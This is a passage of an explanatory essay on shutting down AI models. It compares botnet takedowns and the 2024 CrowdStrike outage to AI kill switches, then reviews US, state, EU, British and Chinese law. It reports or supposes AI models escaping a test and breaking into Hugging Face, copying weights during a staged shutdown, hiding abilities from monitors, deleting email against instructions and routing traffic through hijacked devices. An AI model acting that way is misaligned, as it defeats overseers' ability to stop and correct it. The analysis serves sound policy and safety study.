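That afternoon, Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that WannaCry tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody owned. He registered the address for about $10 to track the infections, without knowing that this would switch the program off worldwide. WannaCry stopped if the address answered, and otherwise locked files and spread. Its creators may have added the check to detect researchers' test systems, which often answer every request.

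The WannaCry kill switch did not unlock files or remove the program, and it didn't help computers that could not reach its web address, such as those on closed networks. A variant of WannaCry stopped production at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, in August 2018. That December, about 630,000 internet addresses contacted the kill switch in one week, according to the company that maintained it. On many of the computers behind those addresses, WannaCry was still starting up, getting an answer from the kill switch and stopping.

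### Sality and XCPE

Some botnets have no command servers. Sality, which dates from 2003, passed instructions from one infected computer to another. According to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026), it had up to a million machines at its peak. On August 31, 2026, the security company CrowdStrike and authorities in four countries cut off the roughly 15,000 that remained.

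CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains how the company cut computers infected with Sality off from the botnet's operator. Each infected computer kept a short list of others it could reach and checked every 40 minutes whether they still answered. It accepted any machine that replied in the right format, so CrowdStrike joined the network, got the real entries removed from the lists and replaced them with its own machines.

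CrowdStrike isolated the computers but left the malware on them. It probably had little choice, because Sality, like Conficker, checked a signature on the files it received. The authorities also seized web addresses from which the computers could have fetched new malware. The operator is still free, and Martin (2026) noted in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* that it was unclear whether they would try to rebuild.

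A much larger takedown followed on November 2, when Google and its partners acted against XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes. The boxes left the factory with the malware installed, and Google concluded that the manufacturer, Videostrong, had built in a back door and sold access to criminals, who used the owners' internet connections for advertising fraud and to hide the source of other people's traffic. Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, reported that the action would probably also cut the botnet's access to more than 10 million other devices, including karaoke machines.

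Google used the courts to take down the domains and servers that controlled the boxes. *Police and Tech Firms Team Up to Dismantle XCPE Botnet* (Muncaster, 2026) explains that owners can't easily remove the back door, because it reinstalls itself when the box restarts. Google also banned Videostrong from making devices that come with Google's apps. The ban may do more than the seizures to make the takedown last, since it affects boxes that haven't been sold yet.

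Even so, Google expects the criminals to find other suppliers. In July, the FBI and its partners disrupted NetNut, a service with at least two million hijacked devices. The Google Threat Intelligence Group observed at the time that operators who lose their own botnet start buying capacity from competitors. Repeat operations are common too. StealC, a program that steals passwords, was a target of an international police operation in June (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*), and police in nine countries had to go after it again in November (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*).

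### Seventy-eight minutes

The botnet defenders struggled to get an order to every machine, whereas CrowdStrike sent a harmful update to millions of machines on July 19, 2024. Its Falcon program watches for attacks on customers' computers and receives frequent small files that describe new threats. At 04:09 UTC, the company released a faulty one for Windows. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to Converge Digest's *CrowdStrike cites errors with its QA process*. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, under 1% of those running Windows. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

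The mistake was that the new file made Falcon look for a 21st piece of information when the rest of the program supplied only 20. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, where an error like this crashes the whole computer.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others crashed every time they started, before they could download the correction. Somebody had to start each one in a special repair mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a long recovery key, which some companies had stored on servers that had crashed too. If half of the 8.5 million computers needed a 15-minute repair by hand, the work would take over a million hours, or more than 500 people working for a year.

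CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that by 5pm Pacific time on July 29, the number of its Windows programs online was back to about 99% of the level in the week before the update. That was almost 11 days after its release, or 200 times as long as the update had been live. The count includes computers that never crashed, so more than 1% of the computers that crashed may still have been down.

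One company can therefore stop machines all over the world in about an hour, and restarting them may take far longer. Recovery was slow because the crash disabled the program that could have received the fix. A halt at an AI developer's gateway doesn't have this problem, since the gateway keeps running and an engineer can reopen it. A stop built into chips or customers' own servers could have it, so such a stop should end inference but leave a small control program running that can accept an order to restart.

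### Why an emergency stop can't go out in stages

Software companies normally guard against such failures with a staged rollout, sending an update to perhaps 1% of machines, waiting to see if anything breaks, and then extending it to 10%, 50% and finally everyone. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% and noticed the crashes in time, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike already released Falcon's larger program updates gradually, but it sent the small threat files to everyone at once so that it could respond quickly. After the failure, it promised to release those files in stages too.

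An order to stop a dangerous model can't wait like this. Suppose that a developer stopped 1% of the copies immediately, 10% after four hours, 50% after eight and the rest after 12. Averaged over all the copies, the extra running time would be

4 × (0.99 + 0.90 + 0.50) ≈ 9.6 hours

For the 2,900 copies estimated earlier for ChatGPT, that comes to nearly 28,000 hours of combined operation by a model that somebody had already judged dangerous. If the model could copy its weights elsewhere, it might need only minutes to do so, and it could detect the shutdown during the first stage.

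The developer can test the shutdown in stages beforehand. On a quiet day, it can stop the copies in one region, check that they have stopped, restart them and move on to the next region. In an emergency, it would then send the same order everywhere at once. Restarting can also be gradual, because a model that returns a few hours late endangers only customers without a fallback.

Rehearsals reduce the risk but don't remove it. CrowdStrike had been releasing files of the same kind since March without trouble, but a bug in its automatic check let the faulty one through. An emergency order should be as simple as possible, with no new code or settings.

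### Hosted models are easier to stop than botnets

Emotet ran on the computers of people who did not know they had it, and its operators were hiding from the police. The operation against it needed authorities in eight countries and took months to finish. A hosted AI model such as Claude has a known developer and runs in data centers whose owners can be found and usually persuaded to cooperate. In June 2026, Anthropic and its cloud partners closed the main channels to Claude Fable 5 in an evening.

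XCPE's 1.3 million TV boxes would also be very poorly suited to running a large model because of its size. A malicious program may take up a few megabytes or less, so it can download in seconds and run unnoticed on almost any device. The trillion-weight model described earlier takes up a terabyte. If each box had two gigabytes of memory to spare, one copy would need 500 boxes. If each transfer from box to box took 50 milliseconds, one token would take 25 seconds, and a reply of 1,000 tokens would take about seven hours.

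Hijacked devices could still be useful to an AI agent that runs on a proper server elsewhere. The agent could send its traffic through them to hide its location, as criminals do, or use stolen passwords to rent more computers. It could also copy botnets' communication methods. Glassworm, a botnet aimed at programmers, had four separate command channels. One used notes attached to transactions on a public blockchain, which nobody can take offline by conventional means, according to CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm*.

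The takedown of the Sality botnet is only partly reassuring. CrowdStrike exploited a protocol that had not changed in 20 years and that the operator could not update. A network of capable AI agents could presumably check one another's identities and fix a weakness after someone had exploited it, so defenders might need to reach nearly every copy on the first attempt.

### Open weights are harder

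Copies of an open-weight model are in one way harder to shut down than a botnet, because they have no command channel. Police could remove Emotet because every infected computer regularly contacted a server they could seize. A downloaded model can run without contacting any server, so there is no traffic to redirect and no scheduled update in which to hide a removal file. This also means nobody can count the copies the way Asghari and colleagues counted the remaining Conficker infections, which kept contacting the sinkhole.

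Emotet's victims would have been glad to lose it, and most of them probably never noticed the police file, but someone who has chosen an open-weight model may want to keep it. The Conficker worm is a discouraging precedent because so many owners failed to remove it, even though hardly any of them could have wanted it.

### Attacks on the stop command

Developers could build a stop command into the software that customers run, which would give every copy the command channel that open weights lack. But such a channel can be captured or misused. The police stopped Emotet by capturing its operators' controls, and criminals can do the same to one another. In January 2026, the operators of a botnet called Kimwolf shared a screenshot that seemed to show that they had access to the control panel of Badbox 2.0, a larger rival, according to Krebs on Security's *Who Operates the Badbox 2.0 Botnet?*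 (2026). In the XCPE case, the company that built the channel misused it.

An attacker who took control of an AI developer's stop command could shut down the model in every hospital and bank that used it, perhaps during another attack. If the same channel could also deliver new software, the attacker could use it to install malicious code. Emotet's update system installed whatever the people controlling its server put there, which is why the police file worked. A stop channel should therefore only be able to stop the model, so that an attacker who takes it over can cause an outage but can't install anything.

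Attackers might also block the shutdown command. After Hutchins registered WannaCry's address, hackers used a botnet to flood it with traffic. If they had knocked it offline, computers still infected with WannaCry could have started locking files again. With the expiring permits described earlier, blocking the permits stops the model instead. That is safer when the model is dangerous, but worse when a hospital depends on it.

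Signatures can keep out forged orders. Conficker's and Sality's operators used them to make sure that nobody else could give their computers new software, and a developer can protect a stop command in the same way. The key then becomes the thing to steal. One remedy is to give keys to five people, perhaps at different organizations, and require any three of them to sign. Suppose that each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year and that each holder has an 80% chance of being reachable within an hour. If the thefts and absences are independent, the choices compare like this:

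| Signatures needed | Chance that a thief gets enough keys | Chance that enough holders are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| One, from a single holder | 5% | 80% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 94% |
| All five | Less than one in a million | 33% |

Requiring any three of five keyholders to stop the model is both safer and faster than relying on a single keyholder. The advantage shrinks if one attack could steal several keys, for example if all five people store them in the same company's system. Three people must also agree that the model should stop, which may take longer than finding them.

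Defenders can also do damage with a genuine order. The security company ImmuniWeb published a comment on the Emotet removal warning that deleting a program remotely could harm computers with unusual configurations. The comment also warned that hostile states might start "cleaning" other countries' computers, and that nobody could then tell a cleanup from an attack. An AI developer that halts its own model on its own machines is unlikely to be mistaken for an attacker. But a government that sent a removal program to strangers' computers to delete a rogue model would look much like an attacker to the owners' security software, and perhaps to their governments.

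## Who can legally order a model shut down?

A government would presumably order a model's developer to halt it before sending a removal program to other people's computers, but few governments have a law designed for such an order. The phrase "kill switch" covers two kinds of rule. A duty to be able to stop a model makes a company build and maintain the controls, but with only this rule, the company might never use them. A power to order a stop lets an official decide when the company must use the controls, but a company without the duty might be unable to comply.

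### California's vetoed bill

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. The bill defined a full shutdown as "the cessation of operation" of the model's training, the model itself and all its derivatives, but it covered the model and its derivatives only where they were "controlled by a developer".

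Because of that limit, a company that had published its weights could have complied by stopping its own copies, even if thousands of strangers kept running theirs. Developers would also have had to write down the conditions under which they would shut a model down, and consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed a way to cut off a customer's machines. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, but the state's attorney general could have sued a developer and asked a court for an injunction.

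Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it selected models by their size and cost, regardless of how risky their uses were. Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) discussed the veto in the podcast episode *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a federal bill with both a duty and a power. OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would give the secretary of homeland security 90 days after enactment to write rules that require companies to maintain four abilities:

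- stopping inference
- ending users' access
- suspending an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the secretary considers risky
- shutting the model down

The bill does not define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference. The term could mean unloading the serving copies or withdrawing the model permanently. Deleting the weights is presumably not an option after an emergency order, because the company would have to preserve them. The secretary would have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The government would have up to 180 days after enactment to issue voluntary standards for shutting down a model, so companies might have to meet the rules three months before they saw those standards.

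The emergency power depends on a "covered incident". The secretary must determine, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that one has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down, or interference with one
- conduct by the model that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
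- concealment by the model of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the item about deaths and damage requires any harm. One of the bill's examples of losing control is a model that alters "operational rules or safety restrictions" without permission. A programming agent that goes beyond its task might do this by editing a settings file. But nothing counts if it happens during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or other structured testing. The definition gives odd results when applied to some cases from earlier sections and two invented ones.

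| Case | Is it a covered incident? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon researchers find a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 | Probably not | The model caused no deaths or large losses, and nobody lost control of it |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Apparently not | The break-in began in a structured test |
| Summer Yue's agent deletes email against her instructions | Possibly, if the bill covers its model | Loss of control has no minimum harm |
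| Criminals use a hosted model for a cyberattack that costs $150 million | Probably | The developer did not intend the conduct, and the damage is over $100 million |
| Engineers find that a model on sale could carry out such an attack, but nobody has tried | No, unless the model hid the ability | Nothing has happened yet |

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill to address problems caused by the Fable 5 and Hugging Face episodes, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* pointed out that the bill's exclusion for testing would apparently keep an event identical to OpenAI's from triggering the emergency power. The Fable 5 jailbreak would probably not trigger it either.

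The bill would allow an emergency order only after an incident has occurred. Some supporters seem to expect a broader power. Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the bill as letting the government act when a model "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill does mention a credible risk, but in connection with the milder measures that companies might have to prepare. The secretary could revise the definitions of covered companies and covered models every year, but only Congress could change the definition of an incident.

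The secretary might also hear about an incident late, because companies would have 15 days to report it. A model that could copy itself would need far less time to make copies.

### After an order

An order has to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company must carry it out, preserve the weights and the operating records, notify users and operators where practicable, and confirm to the secretary that it has complied. The department then checks compliance through an audit, the model's operating data, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review. When Anthropic's API refused requests in June, such a check would have shown whether the serving copies were still loaded, which outsiders could not tell.

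The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to decide, and a request left unanswered counts as refused. A company that used its full 48 hours could wait a week for a decision from the official who issued the order. The company also has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The court could presumably suspend the order while it heard the case, because the rule against suspending an order applies to the request to the secretary. Orders under the bill have no expiration date.

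Fines go up to $2 million a day for breaking the ordinary rules and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The bill applies only if a company earns at least $500 million a year from a model. At that minimum, the company would earn about $1.4 million a day from the model, so the larger fine could be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. A model that earned $10 billion a year would bring in about $27 million a day, which is more than the maximum fine. For the largest companies, the bigger threat is probably that the secretary can refer the case to the attorney general, who can ask a federal court to enforce the order.

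### Companies that the bill leaves out

The bill covers a company if it operates a model that cost more than $100 million to develop, measured by US cloud market prices for the computing. The company must also offer the model to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from it in the previous calendar year. A lawyer told TechTarget that few companies would reach the revenue threshold, which should reassure ordinary businesses that use AI.

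The revenue test can exclude new models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If each model counts as a separate technology, Fable 5 would have been outside the bill when the government wanted it stopped, and could not have come under it before January 2027. Claude Opus 4.1, on sale from August 2025 to August 2026, could have been covered for its last seven months at most. The gap disappears if the whole Claude family counts as one technology. The secretary could decide by rule whether to count models separately or as a family.

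The bill also does not cover models that a company uses only internally, because no third party has access to them. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not released one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in. This is a large omission, since a developer's staff may use its newest model for months before anyone can buy it.

Lieu said in a CNBC interview in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. He called them "a difficult problem" because people can change them however they like after downloading them, according to his office's account, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The bill may still cover some open-weight models, though, because its definition depends on who operates a model rather than who made it. A cloud company that hosted an expensive open-weight model could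 qualify if its customers spent enough. A distilled model might not be covered because it cost far less than $100 million to develop.

H.R. 9917's shutdown duty may be too broad for the companies it covers. SB 1047 applied only to models that the developer controlled. H.R. 9917 doesn't state that limit, and requires a company to be able to stop inference of "a covered technology of such covered entity". On a strict reading, Anthropic would need a way to stop Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, although the Pentagon had objected to the possibility that Anthropic could do this. A court would probably read the duty more narrowly, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding SB 1047's limit.

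### Two more bills, and no vote in sight

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which is probably the bill listed as S. 5417. It would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to give it a kill switch, but would let the companies decide when to use it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

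On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it, as Touchberry (2026) reported in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*. Paul worried that an open-ended requirement could apply to search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into prescription analysis. The cost and revenue thresholds in H.R. 9917 mostly avoid this problem. Paul instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

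Representative Thomas Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, has introduced another kill-switch bill in the House. Feldgoise and colleagues count it among recent proposals to require a switch, and note that only some of these would let officials order its use.

None of the three bills had become law by the end of November 2026. H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Kennedy's bill could still go through the ordinary process, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in September, in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that the Senate's AI bills had no timetable for a vote. Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January expires. Lieu wants H.R. 9917 passed before then, but if it fails, he will be better placed to reintroduce it, because House Democrats have elected him caucus chair and their party takes control of the House in January.

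### Using export law as a switch

The government had no kill-switch law to use against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, so it relied on export controls. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explained the probable method before the order became public. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to have a license for certain exports. The department does not have to publish a proposed rule or invite comments first. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but according to Rozenshtein this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

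Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, and its legal basis looked strained. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by users from particular countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order applied to foreign nationals from every country, and the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use. The letter also cited a law that permits temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

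A more basic problem is that using a model may not involve an export at all. Sending the weights abroad would fairly clearly be an export, but someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, while the weights stay on the servers. For a foreigner inside the United States, the rules apply only if there is a "release" of technology, and the Commerce Department explained in 2016 that seeing something briefly is not necessarily a release. The department has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it.

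The government's best reply is probably distillation. If a foreign company can train its own model on enough of Claude's answers, then access to the answers gives away part of the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the form of a program that computers run. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct the human-readable source code from object code, yet the rule on releases to foreigners doesn't cover object code. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, since companies now distill models with millions of automated requests. Even so, that would be a reason to restrict bulk use, and it would hardly justify cutting off a French engineer who wanted help with a spreadsheet.

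Rozenshtein suggests that some individual answers, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon, might count as controlled technology. That could justify blocking those answers. But to justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block such answers, which was the point in dispute.

An order limited to the weights would have been easier to defend legally, but ordinary users would have noticed nothing. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers needed to fix the problem.

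Export law is also a poor tool for an emergency because it regulates who gets a technology without requiring anyone to shut it down. Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had been able to identify them. If Fable 5 had been breaking into computers on its own, an order about foreign users would not have required Anthropic to stop it.

On June 23 the company Legion Legaltech sued over the order in federal court in Washington. It argued that access to a model is not a release of technology, and that the law protects "informational materials" from this kind of control. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on either argument.

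Other American powers are slower. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, the developer of a photo app, delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The order was part of a settlement that followed a long investigation, and it punished the company for how it had obtained its data.

### What the states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable available, but these rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027 and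 adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

None of the three laws gives state officials the power to order a halt. A company could publish its framework, report every incident on time and still have no rehearsed way to halt its model. If the company had promised to have one, an auditor in Illinois might notice that it was missing.

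On September 18, 2026, two years after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom issued an executive order meant to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. A state panel made recommendations on November 18. Such an order mainly directs the state's own agencies, and a panel can only advise. California would most likely need a new statute, as it did in 2024, to require private companies to build a switch or to let an official order its use.

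Congress might restrict what the states can do. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. A kill switch requirement does not clearly fall under any of those subjects, but a developer could argue that it does. On November 19, one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Lieu also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

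### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union's AI Act contains a duty and a power that apply to different things. The duty, in Article 14, covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants or run critical infrastructure. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. This stop is local, so if an employer stops a hiring tool that runs on Claude, the tool's other customers can keep using it, and everyone else can keep using Claude.

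Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU has postponed it to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to August 2, 2028 for those that are part of products already subject to EU safety law, such as machinery.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission has had this power since August 2, 2026. It can fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

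The procedure is better suited to a stubborn company than to a sudden emergency. The Commission may begin with a structured dialogue, and can make the provider's promises binding if they are good enough. Providers normally get at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, though it can skip this in urgent cases. The order would also apply only to the EU market. An American developer could comply by blocking European customers, and some of them would find a way around the block, as Italians did in 2023. (The Italian regulator had relied on privacy law, since the AI Act did not yet exist.)

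Britain has no equivalent, and in September 2026 its government refused to create a shutdown power for AI. In a crisis, ministers might try using the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows temporary regulations when an emergency threatens serious damage and existing law is not enough. Those regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. They would be of limited use against a model that ran mostly in American data centers.

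Since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have allowed the authorities to order a provider to suspend its service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. The authorities can also arrange technical measures against foreign services that break the rules. The measures cover services for the public in mainland China and deal largely with illegal content and data, so they are closer to a broadcasting regulator's powers than to a plan for a model that is out of control.

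### Who should decide, and on what evidence?

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warned that it was still "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 settles who would decide but is vaguer about what "shut down" means. Its list of incidents includes some trivial events and omits some alarming ones.

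The evidence behind the June order was disputed. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that the government already knew about. Neither the export rules nor H.R. 9917 would require officials to get an independent test before choosing between such accounts.

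Anthropic accepted some government powers of this kind. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. The mandatory testing he proposed would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Amodei also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

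There were reasons to worry about favoritism. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Pete Hegseth, who had already barred Anthropic from Pentagon work, publicly celebrated the order. In *The Fable Fiasco*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked whether the government now had a kill switch it could use on American AI companies whenever anyone reported a vulnerability. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a critic who supports AI oversight called export control the administration's fastest and "least answerable" instrument. Ten days before the order, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing new models and ruled out mandatory licensing.

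H.R. 9917 would improve on this, since it at least lists the grounds for an order and provides for a report to Congress. But the officials the secretary must consult work for the same president, and the report has no deadline. That leaves the appeals court as the main check, and judges often defer to the government on national security.

The bill's sponsors argue that it would be stranger not to have a switch than to have one. In an op-ed published by his office, Rep. Ted Lieu compared the power to order a shutdown to the power to recall contaminated food or dangerous products, and described shutdown as a last resort after milder restrictions. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that customers will trust AI with more important work if someone can stop it.

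The Food and Drug Administration's food recall procedure has protections that the bill lacks. The agency must normally give a company the chance to recall food voluntarily before ordering it to, and the company can have a hearing within two days of the order. The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to maintain the ability to shut their models down. That is strong support for the requirement, but a person could agree with it and still not want the homeland security secretary to decide when a model is shut down.

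Opponents argue that a hasty order can do harm. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, thought the June order had hurt the people who defend computers against attacks, because they lost access to the models too. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) went much further, as its title shows. Attackers could seize a switch, but that risk comes mostly from how engineers build the controls. A law that lets an official telephone a developer to order a shutdown creates less risk than one that requires every copy to accept a remote shutdown command.

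How much evidence an official should need depends on how long the model will stay off. Suppose that a halt costs users c dollars a day for d days, and that it would prevent H dollars of damage if the warning is right. The halt is worth its cost if the probability p that the warning is right satisfies

p > c × d / H

If halting a model costs $50 million a day and the damage it might prevent is $1 billion, a 5% chance of that damage is enough to justify a one-day halt. An 18-day halt, about as long as Fable 5 was unavailable, would require a 90% chance. Evidence that justifies a one-day halt may therefore be far too weak to justify one lasting weeks. A law could allow for this by making an order take effect immediately but expire after perhaps three days unless officials brought stronger evidence to a judge. Independent testers could examine the model in the meantime, since its weights would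 still exist.

People who fear a catastrophe may not accept a shutdown order that expires automatically. They would want the model to stay off until someone showed it was safe. If the possible damage is $1 trillion, a chance of about one in 1,100 justifies the same 18-day halt, and three days may be too short to find a fault that a capable model is trying to hide. Anthropic's customers in June mostly thought they had lost a useful programming tool over a minor flaw. They would want the government to prove the danger or restore access.
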